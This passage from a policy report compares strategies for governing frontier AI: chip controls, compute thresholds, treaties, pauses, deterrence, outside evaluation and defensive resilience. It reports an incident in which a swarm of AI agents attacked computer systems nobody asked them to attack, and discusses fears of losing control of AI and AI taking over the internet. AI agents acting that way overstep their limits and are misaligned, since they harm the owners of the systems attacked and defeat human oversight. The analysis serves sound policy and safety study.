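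To track capabilities, governments would require developers to report what their models can do, any incidents, and how many chips they hold. Barnett also suggests whistleblower protections, outside audits, and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could start diplomacy by telling each other where their main data centers are and what their unreleased models can do.

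MIRI describes a similar route to its treaty. The two countries would first start tracking chips at home and promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits and testing inspections together. Most of these steps would be useful even if the countries never agreed on a ban.

### Acting early on a false alarm

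Barnett argues for starting now because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Governments don't know, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous capabilities in reply to people who would rather pause later. They add that chips will keep spreading in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single frontier laboratory in which the regulator has to set the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. What researchers learn early can protect every later model, while a late pause can't prevent harm that has already occurred. But Gan notes that safety research may become more productive as models improve, which is a reason to save some of the pause for later.

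An early pause can also be a mistake. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats restraint as a way to keep options open, because a society that slows down today can still stop tomorrow if it learns the technology is too dangerous. But it judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a lot by building them. It favors speed limits that change as people learn more.

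In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate the harm from delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to prevent many such deaths. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually at most a few years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. The model includes only people alive now and assumes very large medical gains, both of which favor speed. Even so, some delay is best in the model when the risk is high and safety research is making progress. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

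The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient instead. A follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. But it warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into measures like it later.

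These objections are much stronger against an early ban than against early preparation. Suppose preparation costs $5 billion a year, a ban on frontier training costs $500 billion a year in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. Preparation is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing the catastrophe. The ban would need more than a 1 in 100 chance. The figures are invented, but reasonable people could easily accept the first condition and disagree about the second.

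LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) makes the related argument that some policies avoid the usual conflict between safety and innovation. Tracking capabilities is a good example because it also reduces uncertainty, as the critics want. Keeping the supply chain concentrated is more contentious. CSIS reports that the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to replace American technology from 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the company. CSIS doubts that controls alone speed up China's progress, but the controls have clearly increased the country's desire to become independent.

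### A timetable for two lags

The timetable below counts months from the first model with a dangerous capability. The latest month the coalition can start a response is the capability lag minus the time the response takes. A negative number means the coalition has to start before any model has the capability.

| Response | Months needed | Latest start with a six-month lag | Latest start with a three-year lag |
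|---|---|---|---|
| Get half of users to install a software fix, once someone has reported the flaw | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| Lower the threshold and register the newly covered clusters | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Write national rules on exports or access, at the Dutch pace | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Align a few states that make chips or chipmaking equipment | 11 | −5 | 25 |
| Introduce DNA-synthesis screening | 18 | −12 | 18 |
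| Bring a signed treaty into force, at the pace of the NPT | 20 | −14 | 16 |
| Bring a signed treaty into force, at the pace of the chemical weapons treaty | 52 | −46 | −16 |
| Double a treaty's membership, at the pace of the NPT | 63 | −57 | −27 |

With a six-month lag, patching software and lowering the threshold are the only responses that can wait until the capability appears. Work on access rules must already be under way by then. Recruitment and most biological defenses, if started when the capability appears, will help only against later capabilities.

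With a three-year lag, the members could spend a year testing the model and still have time to align the chip-making states, or to bring a treaty into force if it took no longer than the NPT did. If the alarm proved false, they would have avoided an expensive ban. But if the treaty took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would have to sign it 16 months before the capability existed.

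Members have some influence over which column applies to them. A three-year lag is possible only if outsiders have to train the model themselves and efficiency improves slowly enough. Limits on publishing and access should come early because they give every slower response more time. These limits will help much less if the leading open-weight developers are outside the coalition.

The coalition should start the slowest work first, which means recruiting the most important states, tracking chips and building defenses that help against many threats. It should also pass the laws it needs to restrict access before it has a model to restrict. It can usually wait to lower the threshold until the evidence justifies it. Loss of control is the exception, because the danger may begin during training, when the lag no longer helps. Every control against it has to be in place by month zero, including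 the lower threshold, which would have to be started four months earlier.

### How a pause changes the lag

The lag also changes if the members stop training stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying gets less useful as the follower catches up. If G is the gap, a is the progress from the follower's own research each month, and copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

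T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months.

Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and advances 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. Then δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If all of its progress came from its own research, it would need only 6.

Even that longer period shrinks during a pause. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because it has more computing power by then, even though its models are just as far behind as before. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, faster than recent growth in new AI capacity, so the real decline may be slower. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would be more dangerous from the start, needing only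 4.4 months if it were six months behind and copied nothing.

Reducing copying gains more time in this model than slowing the follower's growth. Halving the rate of copying extends the 12 months to 14.9, compared with 13.3 for halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. This is another reason to restrict outside access early, although Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

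### Signs that call for a change of plan

The members should watch for several signs, including some that would justify looser rules, because they can't rely on a single warning. The gap between their models and a rival's is a poor warning because it can stay constant while the time to respond runs out.

| Sign | Change of plan |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches a restricted capability on private tests | Stop relying on training limits for that capability and spend more on defenses |
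| Someone reaches a capability with a tenth of the expected computation | Recalculate the training lag, and lower the threshold if permitted runs could now reach it |
| A developer trains a strong model across many small sites | Limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing power |
| A non-member suddenly imports many more chips or chipmaking machines | Bring the new controls forward and apply them to undelivered orders |
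| A paused rival's computing power grows quickly while its models stay equally far behind | Pay for more monitoring or agree on a shorter pause |
| AI systems start doing most of the research at a leading laboratory | Monitor inference too, because rules for human researchers will no longer be enough |
| Most hospitals, utilities and laboratories have the defenses that a restriction was meant to allow time for | Lift the restriction |
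| Repeated independent tests find no dangerous abilities in models well above the threshold | Raise the threshold or limit the ban to riskier kinds of training |

No single test result should trigger the last of these changes, because a model may have abilities that testers missed. But a rush of imports or a published model can justify an immediate response, because waiting for certainty would let more chips or copies spread.

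Members should agree on these responses in advance. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep a joint pause for about 19 months if they can respond to a violation as soon as they detect it. That falls to about 15 months if they need a month to respond, and to about 11 if they need two. The exact figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the reason for the decline is more general. The violator gets closer to catching up every month that governments argue about a response.

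## Which combinations analysts favor, and on what timelines

Most analysts combine several of the four responses. The mix depends on which danger they fear most and how much time they expect to have, and early estimates of that time have already turned out to be too long.

### An early estimate of the time available

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extended existing trends in chips, spending and algorithms to project how long access to advanced models could stay limited. By these trends, the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. If export controls worked perfectly, an outsider stuck with older chips would pay about ten times as much for a training run by 2027, but would still match a frontier model after two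 to three years, provided that better algorithms remained widely available.

Scharre correctly predicted that a few large spenders would lead and others would follow. But open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed by only three to seven months, less than a third of the projected delay.

The projection assumed that controls worked and that outsiders trained their own models, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories evaded the controls and drew on American models. Some used smuggled chips, and some rented chips in Southeast Asia, since US law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Laboratories also distilled American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, but there is also evidence of smuggling from US prosecutors, who have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro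 and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Training also seems to have become cheaper faster than Scharre expected. Ho's best guess is that better methods cut the cost of training 10x a year, not counting cheaper chips. The figure of two to three years is therefore best read as what nearly perfect controls might have achieved if costs had kept falling at 2024 rates.

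### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI worries most about losing control of AI, and wants the two leading AI powers to stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere. It proposes a ban on training above a low compute threshold, limits on research into cheaper training, and recruiting other countries, backed by trade penalties and ultimately force. The plan doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. MIRI thinks that the world is far from ready for it and that a halt might have to last decades.

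A halt differs from nonproliferation, in which the leading states keep what they deny to others. Under a halt, nobody would do the research that leads to superintelligence, so a secret project would have to do that research itself undetected, not just hide one final training run. This protection becomes more valuable as training runs shrink, but it would be weaker if a few people could make the necessary discoveries on little hardware, as they could have with many past innovations.

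MIRI's plan would be much less likely to work if a dangerous model needed only a small, ordinary cluster, because inspectors would struggle to find such clusters.

### Deterrence between rivals and denial to small groups

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend different treatment for states and small groups. They are most worried about a state that lets AI systems take over AI research in a bid for dominance, because it could lose control of the process and endanger everyone, or keep control and leave its rivals defenseless.

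They expect rivals to prevent either outcome by sabotaging the project, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly degrade training runs, then openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and bomb the building only as a last resort. To avoid a wider war, states would make these steps clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

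Terrorists and small pariah states are harder to deter, so the major powers would try to keep dangerous AI from them by licensing chip sales, fitting chips with devices that check their location, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring companies to screen for misuse.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. This criticism applies less to MIRI's draft, which includes inspections and allows members to disable a non-member's hardware. Both plans involve inspections and sabotage, but MIRI would negotiate inspections first and keep sabotage in reserve, while Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI doubts that the threat would be enough, since some powerful actors may be too convinced that they can win the race.

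Deterrence also works only if a rival can see the project, which gets harder as training takes fewer chips. A state trying to overtake the frontier would still need a large cluster, so deterrence between major powers should last longer than efforts to deny capabilities to small groups. To support denial, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between training computation and benchmark performance. But the correlation does not show how long a particular capability will stay out of reach, because the computation it requires keeps falling.

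The plan gives no date for superintelligence, but the standoff is not meant to last for decades. Evidence that automated AI research can run unnoticed would most weaken the case for the plan. If such research moved ten times as fast as human research, a project that stayed hidden for three months would make two and a half years of progress at the human pace.

### A longer lead and a slower frontier

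Anthropic and Amodei set out their package in several documents whose emphasis changed during 2026. In May the company feared most that China's government would reach the most powerful AI first or draw level. Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028. It argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing off foreign data centers, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and acting against distillation.

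The delay formula gives a rough check of that figure. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If both countries put the same share of their computing power into their largest training runs and gain equally from better methods, China would trail by ln(11) ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. That is about 26 months if g is 3, a year if g is 10, and seven months if g is 60. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible at the middle estimates of efficiency but not at the high ones, and only if distillation stops.

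Anthropic would probably object that the two countries don't gain equally, because finding better methods takes computing power too. That is a fair point as long as the methods stay secret.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and admit any country that came to accept their standards. At home, governments would require outside tests of models above a compute threshold and could block the release of dangerous ones. Alex Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that these rules mostly concern the release of powerful AI, whereas survival depends on restricting its development worldwide.

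By September, loss of control had become a much more prominent concern. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

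The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay also asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported an angry response from China's commerce ministry. Denying a country chips while asking for its cooperation is awkward, but may still be possible. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

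*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the second step. Its most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

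A waiting period doesn't need a compute threshold, so cheaper training doesn't weaken it among the companies that obey it. But it may not gain much time. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) modeled the proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model.

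| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Two months is still far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to use for safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on the essay's assumption that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

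The two halves of the package depend on each other. A two-month delay would use up a third of a six-month lead but only a twelfth of a two-year lead, so a longer lead makes it easier for American companies to slow down. If the United States closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation, and Chinese laboratories still stayed only a few months behind, the package would lose its basis.

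### Proposals between a halt and a waiting period

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

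The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a more cautious step in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). The United States would use its existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. The recommendations came after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research. Preparing the guidelines and verification methods would help with either Lifland's plan or MIRI's, and little would be lost if neither goes ahead.

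### Defenses first, with limited delay

Toner's adaptation-buffer proposal mainly addresses the misuse of models that have become cheap and widely available. Companies would delay wide release for a limited time while governments and businesses built defenses. Bernardi and colleagues add a method for choosing those defenses and apply it to some gradual forms of loss of control. Neither plan assumes a date for superintelligence, but both require enough warning before a capability spreads and people who act on that warning.

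Acting on the warning has been harder than getting it, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing shows. If large budgets and more reviewers didn't speed up patching, the argument for holding models back longer would be much stronger.

Pilz, Heim and Brown rely more on frontier companies. The largest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, so these developers should test their models for dangers and share what they find. Governments would use the warning to build defenses, and would try to stop a capability from spreading only if it was especially dangerous.

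Anthropic's first step in September, giving outside evaluators broad access, puts this oversight into practice. The company let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine private data behind its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, a judgement outsiders could not have made from public information.

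This kind of oversight fails if the first dangerous model comes from somewhere else, such as a small biology company. It also does little good if governments are warned but have no defense ready.

### Doubts about the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and other countries will eventually learn to make them. AI's military value also rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position. They accept that export controls delay the technology's spread, but not that controls can stop it.

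Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards and existing regulators, such as those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. They call superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, and so assume a fairly gradual future. Their doubts about keeping AI exclusive look stronger after the release of GLM-5.3. But their suggestion that AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction might be only hypothetical seems harder to defend now that open models can build working cyberattacks, though the evidence on biology remains less direct.

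In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions gain a few months at most. They would spend much more on helping schools, hospitals and power companies withstand attacks. They accept modest measures to give defenders time, such as voluntary testing before release. But they want a high bar for "extraordinary" interventions, which act before any harm has occurred, burden people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

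Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience plan still works after a breakthrough makes training cheap, but it is politically difficult. A president can order one company to withdraw a model, while resilience needs money and cooperation from Congress, many agencies and thousands of local organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done this poorly so far. A single attack too destructive to recover from, or a system that people couldn't shut down, would undermine the whole approach.

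### How soon AI might automate its own research

The best recent evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

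Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because the company optimises less for benchmarks.

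Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the result, and it may not extend to messier real-world tasks. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure.

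Forecasters still disagree about what comes next.

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which AI research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a provisional chance of 65%, as Digg reported in November 2026.
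- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.
- The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, with about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

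These forecasts concern different milestones, so a coalition can't average them. But even Erdil's one-in-five chance justifies planning for a very short timeline.

The capability lag depends heavily on whether outsiders speed up too. If a follower is six months behind and both it and the leader double their pace, the lag shrinks to three months, which gives defenders half as long to prepare. If only the leader doubles its pace, the follower will be 18 months behind after a year. Open-weight models haven't clearly fallen further behind released closed ones, but METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it considers its methods worth copying, so a coalition has good reason to protect them.

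### How the timeline changes the choice

If AI research is automated within two years, the slowest responses, such as a treaty negotiated from scratch, won't be ready in time. The halt MIRI argues for would be most urgent then, but the United States and China would need to agree on an emergency pause before they had a full treaty. Lifland's sequence of a pause followed by negotiations suits this case better.

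Deterrence also becomes more attractive on this timeline because it doesn't require a treaty, although hurried governments would be more likely to misread each other. The oversight that Pilz and colleagues recommend would matter more, since automated research would probably begin at the largest laboratories. The longer lead that Anthropic favors would be especially valuable but hard to create in time, since even close allies took most of a year to align their chip controls. Defenses would help only where people could install them quickly. Plans based on ordinary standards-setting would be weakened most, because much of the danger could arrive before the standards were ready.

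If automation takes between two and ten years, the ranking changes. Toner's approach gains the most, because there would be time to stockpile masks, screen DNA orders and replace weak software. A treaty would also have time to enter into force, but a limit set at a fixed capability would become very hard to enforce, because a single chip could be enough to reach it. MIRI's package would then depend mainly on its restrictions on research.

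A lead based on chips would probably shrink over the same period, because China would be developing its own supply. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the standoff to be temporary, so their plan would also need inspections to replace it.

If automating research takes longer than ten years, as Erdil's median implies, the skeptics have the strongest case. Even if the computation needed for a fixed capability fell only 3x a year, it would fall 59,000-fold in a decade, and a compute threshold would then control little. An early halt would have delayed many benefits, while stronger hospitals and safer software would have been useful throughout. A long timeline is still no reason to postpone defenses, because dangerous misuse could come much earlier, as today's models already help attackers and continue to spread.

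### Disagreements about facts and values

Toner argues that governments can't keep a capability scarce while the frontier advances and training gets cheaper. MIRI largely agrees, and is not optimistic about avoiding disaster if progress continues at anything like its present pace, but it argues that frontier progress need not continue. They disagree mostly about the factual question of whether the leading governments can stop that progress, and for how long.

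MIRI's reply is stronger for future capabilities than for existing ones. A halt could prevent a more dangerous model from appearing, but outsiders could still match the models that companies trained before the halt. MIRI's plan would therefore still need some of Toner's defenses.

Some other disagreements are factual and could narrow with more evidence. Anthropic thinks better enforcement can extend a lead of months to a year or two, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect only months. A serious effort to stop distillation and illicit chip access would test this. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland expects the problem to take much longer to solve.

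Analysts also disagree about whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, where defenses are slow and old software often stays in use. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years, automated tools have found software flaws better than people can, and that free access to these tools helped defenders.

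Evidence can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar standard for losing control of AI, and fear that governments in a race would accept a more than 10% chance of it.

Two advisers could agree on every forecast and still choose different packages because they disagree about which disaster would be worse or who should bear the burden of preventing it. Amodei rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. MIRI considers an uncontrolled superintelligence so dangerous that the rivalry between the United States and China should come second. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting companies and researchers for harms that other people commit.

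| Package | Danger feared most | Timeline assumed | Combination | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Loss of control | No fixed date; the halt may need to last decades | US-China halt, low thresholds, research limits and active recruitment | A small, ordinary cluster can train a dangerous model |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state's bid for dominance through automated AI research | No fixed date; a temporary standoff | Deterrence between rivals, denial to small groups | Automated research can run without rivals noticing |
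| Anthropic and Amodei | Authoritarian dominance and, increasingly, loss of control | Transformative AI by about 2028 | Chip controls and action against distillation, then a slower frontier | China stays months behind even after the loopholes close |
| Toner; Bernardi and colleagues | Mainly misuse of widely available models | No fixed date; enough warning before capabilities spread | Defenses first, with limited delay | Defenses remain too slow even with generous funding |
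| Pilz, Heim and Brown | Dangerous capabilities that spread from the frontier | No fixed date; leaders reach new capabilities first | Oversight of the largest developers, defenses, denial in extreme cases | A dangerous capability first appears outside the supervised companies |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Ordinary misuse and unsafe deployment | Gradual progress | Standards and existing regulators | One breakthrough gives its owner a decisive advantage |
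| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misuse, and excessive government power | Capabilities spread within months | Resilience, with only modest restrictions | An attack is too destructive to recover from |
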